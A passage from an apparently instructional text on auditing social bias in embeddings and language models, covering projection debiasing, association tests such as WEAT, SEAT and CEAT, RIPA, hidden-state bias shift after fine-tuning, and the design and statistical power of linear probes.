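A word's gender lean is its dot product with this direction, g. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", while "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues had American crowdworkers rate the occupations as female-stereotyped, male-stereotyped or neutral, and the ratings correlated at 0.51 with the words' positions on the she–he axis.

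The same direction offers a way to remove bias. For every word that should be neutral, the method subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g, then restores the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

Afterwards, the word's dot product with g is exactly 0. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. However, the adjusted vectors no longer reflect that people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

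To test the method, the researchers used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to "she is to he". Most raters saw a gender stereotype, such as "nurse is to surgeon", in 19% of the analogies before the change and 6% afterwards. The new vectors did about as well as the old ones on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

### The bias that remained

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remains in word embeddings after the gender direction is removed. Removing that direction changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its position relative to most other words. Suppose that the first of three entries in each vector is the gender direction, with positive values leaning towards women, and that "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their cosine is 0.36 + 0.512 = 0.87. Setting the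 first entry to zero and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is now 0.80, so the two words are still close together even though neither leans towards women any more.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then clustered these words' debiased vectors into two groups without using any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

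They found similar results with a second method, which trains vectors from scratch to keep gender information in one entry that users can discard. They also ran WEAT with first names in place of words such as "girl" and "brother", and still found significant links between gender and careers, maths and science.

These are the easiest cases, because the experiments used the most strongly gendered words. Some of the words may also cluster for reasons other than gender. For example, the male-leaning ones included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", which are all about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are close because of their meaning. They had also described the problem that Gonen and Goldberg measured, calling it "indirect bias". In their example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football",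 and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

Distinguishing gender from topic does little to prevent bias in practice. A résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions could favour words that are common on men's résumés, whether those words cluster because of gender or because of sport. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a score of 0 on the gender direction that the vectors no longer contain information about gender.

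In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) partly defend the projection method. They prove that, under certain conditions, it gives the same result as training on text in which neutral words are equally associated with both words of each chosen pair. The conditions include leaving the vectors at their original lengths, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not do. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the clusters.

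### From words to sentences

Newer language models have no single vector for "nurse" that an auditor could put into WEAT. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tried to solve this with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT puts each word into several bland template sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", takes one vector for each sentence, and applies the WEAT formulas.

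May and colleagues tested seven systems. A simple one that averages GloVe vectors showed most of the associations that Caliskan and colleagues had found, but the newer models often did not. For the association of male names with careers and female names with family, the averaged vectors had an effect size of 1.74, compared with 0.08 for BERT and −0.38 for ELMo, another early language model. Neither the BERT nor the ELMo result was significant.

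Other results made May and colleagues doubt the test, so it may not show that newer models were less biased. Testing whether a model links maths with men and arts with women should give much the same result as testing the same link with science in place of maths. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. For GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, they were 0.89 and 0.0001, so the stronger evidence was for the science association. ELMo's results were also odd on three versions of the test for European American and African American names. The versions with fewer words should have given weaker evidence, but the p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001 as the lists got shorter.

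The researchers suggest two explanations. The templates may be less neutral to a model than they look to a person, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how similarly these models represent two sentences. In the upper layers of many language models, hidden states for different words point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity can reveal little about meaning. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence".

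Researchers encountered this limit again when they used SEAT to check whether debiasing had worked. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT found no significant bias in a debiased version of BERT on four of six test sets, and that the results became erratic when the templates included more context. The paper concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT. The four null results don't show this by themselves, because successful debiasing would also produce them. The erratic results are better evidence, because adding a few words to a template should not change whether the test finds bias.

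### From one context to thousands

Another approach is to keep the word's own vector and vary its context. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used the hidden state at the word, but still relied on short templates. The result can depend on the context. When BERT fills the gap in "Men excel in ___" and "Women excel in ___", its completions fit stereotypes about science and sport. But in "The man is known for his ___" and the matching sentence about a woman, it gives "wit" for both.

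Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, who give this example, replaced the templates with sentences from 500 million Reddit comments. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

1. Find comments that contain each word on the WEAT lists, and record the word's vector in each comment.
2. Pick one of these vectors at random for every word, and calculate the WEAT effect size.
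3. Repeat this 10,000 times to get a distribution of effect sizes.
4. Combine them into a weighted average. Each effect size has a weight of 1 / (its own variance + the variance between samples), so the less certain estimates count for less.

Sampling is necessary because the number of combinations grows fast. Four sets of five words, with two contexts for each word, allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

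The measured size of the same bias varied widely from one set of contexts to another. Effect sizes from earlier work with templates were single points within these distributions, so two teams could have used the same model and word lists and reached different conclusions. The combined effects were all statistically significant, but some went against the stereotype. One test compared Mexican American women with European American men, using traits that people associate with Mexican American women but not with women or Mexican Americans in general. The combined effect was 1.51 for ELMo and −0.32 for GPT-2.

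With 10,000 samples, even a small average effect can be statistically significant, so the size and spread of the effects are more informative than the p-value. Guo and Caliskan also ranked ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. That ranking is hard to interpret because they combined all of ELMo's layers but used only the top layer of the others, where cosine similarity may work less well. CEAT measures bias in sentences that Reddit users wrote in 2014, and sentences from another source, such as news articles or medical notes, might give different results.

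### How much depends on the chosen words?

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how easily someone could manipulate WEAT. They compared "door" with "curtain", using one word for each attribute. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both tests gave the maximum effect size of 2, with a p-value of 0.

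With one word in each target set, the effect size had to be 2 or −2, because the standard deviation is always half the gap between the two scores, however small that gap is. The p-value was 0 because of how the formula treats ties. Caliskan and colleagues describe p as the chance of a difference as large as the observed one "or greater", but their printed formula counts only splits that give a strictly greater value. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the printed formula gives a p of 0 for whichever word scores higher. Their description would give 0.5, which is not evidence of a difference.

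So the trick doesn't undermine a test that uses 8 or 25 words per set, especially when psychologists chose the words years earlier for another purpose. But it shows that auditors should choose their word lists before looking at the results, and also report the results for other reasonable lists. The inconsistent results from SEAT suggest that longer lists alone don't solve the problem.

### Word frequency and an alternative to cosine

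Ethayarajh and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to word lists of any size. In word2vec and GloVe, the dot product of two vectors reflects how often the words occur together, and a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so word frequency affects the measurement.

Suppose the vector for "door" has length 5 and a dot product of 12 with both "he" and "she". By Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition, "door" is unbiased. But if "he" has length 4 and "she" has length 3, the cosines are 12/20 = 0.6 and 12/15 = 0.8, and "door" seems to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The same arithmetic can also hide bias. If the dot product with "he" were 16, "door" would lean male by their definition, but both cosines would be 0.8.

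The problem is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common in most texts. It is likely to matter more for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't form natural pairs. A similar question arises for recommenders, where popular items can have longer vectors, because cosine similarity ignores vector length.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, it starts with the first principal component, b, of the differences between paired words' vectors. A word's score is the dot product of its vector w with b, without dividing by the length of w. If each pair has the male word first, a positive score means a male association.

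RIPA also lets an auditor calculate from the training text what a word's score should be and compare that with its score in the embedding, because dot products in these embeddings correspond to word counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec's training method did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the text. But it did amplify the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and of words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

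RIPA needs matched pairs, which are easy to find for gender but not for race. There is no obvious reason to pair "Jamel" with "Adam" rather than "Harry". *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) used RIPA to measure how strongly single words were associated with gender, but did not report RIPA scores for indirect bias, partly because the choice of pairs can change the scores considerably. RIPA's link to word counts also holds only for embeddings like word2vec and GloVe, not for the hidden states of a modern language model.

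### What a single score hides

Even with well-chosen words, d can't show which associations produced it. In the worked example, the male names were closer to career words and the female names were closer to family words. If the male names instead scored 0.35 and 0.47 and the female names 0.25 and 0.13, all four would be closer to career words, and the gap between the group averages would shrink from 0.88 to 0.22. The effect size would still be 1.52, because d doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score or when every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

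The multilevel embedding association test (ML-EAT) addresses this by reporting results at three levels. The top level is the usual comparison of both target sets with both attribute sets. The middle level gives a separate effect size for each target set, which shows, for example, whether female names lean towards family or just lean less towards careers than male names do. The bottom level reports the association between each target set and each attribute set. The method sorts the results into nine patterns and plots them on a chart with four quadrants. Researchers have applied it to word embeddings from different periods, to GPT-2 and to CLIP, the model of pictures and captions from Section 2.

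An auditor would need to describe the two patterns differently, because "the model links women with family" would be true of the original example but false of the altered one. The extra levels make a result easier to interpret, but they don't make the measurements more reliable, because they still rely on the same words and the same cosines.

### Comparing a large model with its earlier version

Bai and colleagues turned the association test into a prompt, but anyone with white-box access to a model can still run such tests on its hidden states. Researchers have recently used them to check whether fine-tuning (further training on new data) has made a model more biased.

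In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) adapt SEAT to compare a fine-tuned model with a reference, usually the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can distort the whole vector space, so a change in a SEAT score might reflect that distortion rather than a change in bias. To reduce this problem, they run 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences through each model and describe a sentence by its cosine similarity to every anchor. This list of 1,000 numbers is the sentence's relative representation, and each number measures similarity to the same anchor in both models.

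The method then takes sentences about a group, positive sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" and negative ones such as "This person is unreliable". For each model, it calculates

B = average distance to negative sentences − average distance to positive sentences

using the straight-line distance between relative representations. The bias shift, ΔB, is B for the fine-tuned model minus B for the reference. Suppose the original model's average distances are 5.0 to the negative sentences and 4.6 to the positive ones, so B = 0.4. If they are 4.7 and 4.8 after fine-tuning, B = −0.1 and ΔB = −0.5. The group has moved towards the negative sentences, which Jeliński and colleagues count as an increase in bias.

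To test this, they fine-tuned small Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and on harmful data, then blended the weights of the two versions in different proportions to get models ranging from safe to harmful. They compared ΔB with changes on three tests of the models' outputs. The table shows the correlations, first for ordinary fine-tuning and then for LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. A strongly negative correlation is a good result because ΔB should fall as output bias rises.

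| Output test | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful replies) | −0.67 / −0.61 | −0.68 / −0.65 | −0.37 / −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust (agreement with stereotypes) | −0.82 / −0.77 | −0.84 / −0.75 | −0.34 / −0.14 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text about groups) | −0.19 / −0.43 | −0.62 / −0.50 | −0.31 / −0.25 |

Fifteen of the 18 correlations were statistically significant. The method also separated cases of increased bias from the rest better than SEAT did on WildGuardMix and DecodingTrust, while neither method was consistently better on ToxiGen. On the WildGuardMix test with Llama, a randomly chosen case of increased bias had a more suspicious ΔB than a randomly chosen case from the rest 96% of the time, compared with 78% for SEAT and 50% for guessing. Using only the anchors or only the straight-line distance did about as well as SEAT, and it isn't clear why combining them works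 so much better.

The blended models might have been unusually easy to rank, so Jeliński and colleagues also trained 21 Llama models separately, with different amounts of harmful data. The correlation was −0.87 on DecodingTrust but only −0.58 on WildGuardMix and −0.38 on ToxiGen. ΔB changed abruptly between 0% and 10% harmful data, so it was better at detecting harmful fine-tuning than at measuring how much harmful data was used.

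ΔB also can't reliably identify which groups a model has become biased against. Unlike WEAT, it doesn't compare one group with another, so a model that became more negative about every group would score as more biased. Part of the shift may come from changes in how readily a model refuses requests, which the researchers did not separate from bias. Because the score is relative, a model that started out badly biased and stayed that way would have a ΔB near 0.

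The check took about three minutes per model, while the output tests took between nine minutes and two and a half hours. A developer could run it after every round of fine-tuning and save the slower tests for models it flags. Training a model to keep ΔB small would be riskier, since Jeliński and colleagues warn that the text it writes may not be any less biased.

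## What can a trained probe show, and when does it mislead?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as a writer's gender, from a model's representations. Unlike an association test, it does not depend on the auditor's word lists or on cosine similarity. If it succeeds on texts outside its training data, the representations contain something correlated with the attribute. It is difficult to identify what that is, and also difficult to interpret a probe that fails.

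### How to build a linear probe

The auditor starts with labelled texts, such as 1,000 messages whose writers stated their gender. She runs each message through the language model, without changing the model, and saves the hidden state from one layer, either at a single position, such as the last token, or averaged over all positions. Each message becomes one vector, h, with several thousand entries.

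A logistic regression then learns a weight for each entry, w, and a constant, b, which turn the vector into a probability:

p(woman) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose h and w have only two entries each, with h = (2, −1), w = (0.9, 0.4) and b = −0.4. Then w·h + b = 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the writer is a woman. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The trained w is an attribute direction, much like the concept vectors in TCAV.

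A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training texts almost perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so only its results on held-out texts count. Texts by the same person, or from the same sentence template, should all go in either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the person or the template.

Accuracy, the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly, is misleading when one group is much larger. If men wrote 90% of the messages, a probe that always answers "man" is 90% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen text by a woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one by a man. Suppose three women's texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three men's texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman's text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so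 the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### When the probe does the learning

If a probe can tell occupations that people associate with women from those they associate with men, the model may represent the two groups differently. But the probe may instead have memorised a label for each occupation it was trained on, which would be enough to succeed if the same occupations appear in the test texts.

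Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

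| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at learning random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its score. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

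*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

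Researchers now tailor control tasks to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detected more than position. An auditor who suspects that a gender probe has memorised occupations could likewise train a control probe after giving each occupation a random gender label.

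### Reading a chatbot's guesses about its user

A chatbot may adjust its answers to the kind of person it appears to be talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show on screen how LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, internally represented a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

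Chen and colleagues had no suitable collection of real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. After each conversation they added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the same for another attribute, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token. On held-out conversations, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

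Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this accuracy the raw text could explain. He trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model at all. They did about as well as the probes:

| Attribute | Probe on hidden states | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's chats and tested on LLaMa2Chat's | Most common answer |
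|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | no data | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so it could be identified with a simple word count. The lower scores in the fourth column suggest that some of the clues were patterns in the generating model's writing, unrelated to the attribute.

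Garg proposes reporting every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers trained a probe to detect whether statements are true, using comparisons between numbers, then tested it on Spanish–English translations. It was 97% accurate, while a classifier that used only the wording got 49%. The probe recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the headroom between the classifier's accuracy and 100%, so wording can't explain its success. A probe for the gender of chatbot users was 94% accurate against a baseline of 92%, so it recovered (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 25% of the headroom. The headroom there is so small that a change of two percentage points in the probe's accuracy could move the result to 0% or 50%.

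Garg concludes that these accuracy figures can't settle whether LLaMa2Chat has an internal representation of its user. Chen and colleagues had other evidence that it does. They shifted the hidden states along directions found by a second set of probes, and the chatbot's answers changed accordingly. When they set the user to low socioeconomic status, for example, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there were none.

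They also tested the dashboard on 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the dashboard showed it treating him as a woman. The probe got his gender wrong, but apparently because it correctly detected how the chatbot had classified him. An auditor who scores such a probe against users' real attributes will count this as a probe failure, even though the model's misclassification is what she wants to find.

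### Stereotypes as clues, and real conversations

Chen and colleagues' synthetic users revealed their gender mostly through stereotyped interests, so the probes might have learned the stereotypes from the training chats. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) avoided this by training probes only on introductions in which the user either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no such information. The training data therefore contained no stereotypes, and the probes could output "no information".

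The researchers then applied the probes to 14,000 conversations, built from templates, about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters. When a user stated no identity but mentioned stereotyped interests, the probes often detected the matching group, especially for gender and race. In all three models, stereotyped topics could override a gender that the user had stated at the start. When a man talked about clothing design, for instance, Gemma 2 treated him as a woman. A second measure, based on the probability each model assigned to the words for the different groups, also showed models inferring identity from stereotypes. This makes it less likely that the probes were just giving wrong results on unfamiliar text.

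Real conversations contain far fewer clues. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used 8,011 chats from people in 75 countries and 26,521 from people in India and the United States, all of whom had reported their own characteristics. No person's chats appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers scored the probes with macro-averaged F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases, gives every group equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. In the later layers of Gemma 3 12B, probes for most attributes beat simple baselines on the Indian and American chats but generally scored below 0.3.

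Part of the reason may be that the researchers supplied the opening question in about three quarters of the Indian and American chats, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, which left users less room to reveal themselves. But Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, also struggled with the other collection, in which people chose what to write. When asked directly to guess seven characteristics, it did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

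The topic of a conversation predicted the models' later advice better than the user's demographics did. For example, whether the earlier chat was about job hunting or travel affected the salary a model recommended. Topic can also confound any probe for user attributes. If women in a dataset ask about travel more often than men, a probe that detects travel will score above chance on gender. An auditor can check for this by testing the probe on men and women who discussed the same topic.

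### The same model can score 1.0 or 0.7

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2. They built 340 counterfactual pairs covering gender, race, religion and age, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Every probe had an AUC of 1.000 across the 24 combinations of model and attribute.

They then mixed in sentences with no demographic marker, such as ones about "a person", and labeled these at random. When only 30% of the 300 sentences had a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models had not changed, so neither number measures how biased they are.

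Hai and Li derive a formula for the best AUC that any linear probe can reach. It depends on the marked fraction, α, and the separation, s. The separation is the distance between the two groups' average hidden states, in units of how much the hidden states vary within a group:

best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(3) is 0.999. The formula follows from the definition of AUC. Draw one text from each group and ask how often the probe ranks them correctly:

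- Both texts have a marker with probability α². Their average scores are s apart, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). The √2 is there because both scores vary.
- Exactly one text has a marker with probability 2α(1 − α). The model assumes that neutral texts lie halfway between the groups, so the distance is only s/2.
- Neither text has a marker with probability (1 − α)². The probe can only guess, so it is right half the time.

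For s = 8 and α = 0.3, Φ(8/√2) is almost exactly 1 and Φ(8/(2√2)) is 0.998:

best AUC = 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49/2 = 0.090 + 0.419 + 0.245 ≈ 0.75

A larger separation would barely raise the AUC. Even with infinite s, the AUC is 0.755, because in 49% of comparisons neither text contains any clue. At α = 1, any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of nearly 1. The estimated separation was about 8 for gender in Qwen and 40 for age in the largest GPT-2, but both scored 1.000, so perfect scores on counterfactual pairs cannot be used to rank models.

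Hai and Li prove that, under the same assumptions, the formula caps the performance of every possible classifier, so a more powerful probe can't exceed the limit either. When they tried two kinds of nonlinear probe on the six models, both usually did worse than the linear one, with median drops in AUC of 0.068 and 0.015.

### How many texts does an audit need?

An AUC slightly above 0.5 may be due to chance. If the hidden states contain no relevant information, the AUC on n held-out texts, half from each group, still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance.

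To detect a real signal reliably, the expected AUC has to be far enough above 0.5. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a signal that exists. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.645 and 0.842, which add up to 2.487, so she needs

AUC − 0.5 ≥ 2.487/√(3n), or n ≥ 2.487² / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

The table applies this to a separation of 8. The last column is for cross-validation, in which the auditor splits the texts into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others. The pooled scores vary more than those from a single held-out set, so Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of texts needed.

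| Texts with a marker | Best possible AUC | Held-out texts needed | Texts needed with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.754 | 32 | 63 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 231 | 452 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 876 | 1,716 |
| 2% | 0.520 | 5,306 | 10,400 |

For a given number of texts, the audit will probably find nothing if the marked fraction is below a certain threshold. The theoretical thresholds are minimums because they assume the best possible probe. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the true separation, real probes needed a marked fraction about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold.

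If an audit of 300 texts, 2% of them marked, finds an AUC close to 0.5, the auditor should conclude that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. The audit would probably have found nothing even in a model that separated the groups perfectly. A null result from a large enough sample is more informative, but only about separations at least as large as the one the auditor planned for. With 10% of texts marked, detecting a separation of 1 takes about 2,700 held-out texts instead of 231.

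The 1.4 came from running the whole procedure on pure noise. Hai and Li repeated cross-validation with five different random splits. An earlier version of their test treated the five results as independent, although they all came from the same texts. That version found a signal in the noise 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone who probes many models and attributes can easily produce false alarms this way.

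### How well the six models fitted

The formula assumes that hidden states form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, that neutral texts are centred halfway between them, and that neutral texts contain no information about the label. The halfway assumption was roughly right for 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were religion in two sizes of GPT-2.

Hai and Li estimated s once for each combination, from the marked sentences alone, and used it to predict the AUC at nine marked fractions. The predictions were off by 0.015 on average and by 0.048 at worst, for gender in BERT. The fit is good, but it is a weak test of s because the estimated separations were all so large that the formula predicts almost the same curve for every model. The experiment mainly confirms that unmarked texts dilute the signal as expected.

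The estimates of s also depend on how the sentences are worded. When another language model rewrote the templates in more natural language, the separation fell by about half on average, and from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen. All six models are small or old by current standards, and every test compared only two groups and used only English.

The third assumption held because Hai and Li assigned the neutral labels at random. In real text, neutral sentences can carry a signal too, and the formula then no longer applies. The researchers took 160 neutral sentences about occupations such as nursing and labelled each by whether men or women dominate the job in the United States. A probe trained only to separate sentences like "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. When Hai and Li made the neutral labels follow the stereotype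 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5.

An auditor can learn more from this side experiment than from the perfect scores. A model must distinguish "he" from "she" to write correct English, so a probe that detects the difference is not evidence of a stereotype. A direction learned from pronouns that also sorts occupations is much closer to such evidence. Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences reached an AUC of 1.000, but there were only 16 occupations, each in about ten sentences, so the probes may have memorised the occupations. A control task with random labels for the occupations could test that.

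Hai and Li also scanned every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and BERT. With mixed texts, the last layer was never the best, and in five of eight cases the best was layer 1 or 2. Explicit markers are single words, so it makes sense that early layers represent them clearly. A stereotype that depends on a whole paragraph may be easier to find in later layers.

### Probes under chain-of-thought prompting

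Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this changes the bias inside a model or only its answers. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question had a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and an "unknown" option, which was always correct.

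The effect on the answers was mixed. With reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of "unknown" answers rose from 43% to 76% on the BBQ benchmark and from 32% to 40% on StereoSet. But on StereoSet, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers also widened, from 15 to 20 percentage points.

The researchers then trained probes on hidden states from three Qwen models to predict which kind of answer the model had chosen. Agreement was mostly high with and without reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered agreement on StereoSet in all four layers examined, in one case from 100% to 85%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised agreement on a third benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, in all four. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that reasoning changes only the surface.

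The probes don't support so strong a conclusion. They used the hidden state at the answer token, after the model had chosen an option, so high agreement may mean only that the state reflects the answer, as it would in an unbiased model. The probes were also nonlinear, with two layers, and the study doesn't report control tasks for them. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test sets had only about 40 questions each, so a single question changed agreement by about 2.5 percentage points.

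A probe's accuracy can mislead when one answer dominates. On BBQ, the larger Qwen model almost always answered "unknown". Several probes agreed with it 99.8% of the time but had a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.499, roughly what a probe would get by always predicting "unknown". The researchers excluded these probes and acknowledge that leakage between the training and test data could have inflated the other scores. A better test would probe hidden states from before the answer for a stereotype that the answer doesn't reveal.

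### Putting a hidden state into words

A probe can only find an attribute that the auditor has labelled. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, lets the auditor ask about a hidden state in ordinary language. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, explain it with a purple broccoli:

1. Give the model a sentence that describes a broccoli as purple, and save the hidden state at "broccoli".
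2. Give it a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The color of x is green or purple?"
3. While the model processes the second prompt, replace the hidden state at x with the saved one.
4. Let the model answer.

The second prompt never mentions broccoli, so any sign of it in the answer must come from the saved state. An auditor could use the same steps with the hidden state at "nurse" and ask whether x is "he" or "she", without training a classifier.

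The model may still answer "green" for the purple broccoli. Its saved state contains information about the purple colour, but also identifies the vegetable as broccoli, which the model has learned is usually green. Gong and colleagues tested four models on objects and colours. When a model strongly associated an object with one colour, its answers matched the description less often, by 18.84% on average, than when it had no strong association.

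The same thing could happen with gender. If a text describes a male nurse, the hidden state at "nurse" may encode that he is male, but the readout may still be "she". The auditor would then report that the model had represented the man as a woman, when the stereotype had entered only during the explanation. The stereotype would still be the model's own, since the same model produces the hidden state and explains it, but the auditor would have wrongly attributed it to the hidden state.

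Gong and colleagues' remedy is to ask the question twice, once with the saved state and once with the plain word "broccoli" in its place. The second run shows what the model expects without any context. Their method then calculates a new score for each possible answer:

new score = (1 + k) × score with the saved state − k × score with the plain word

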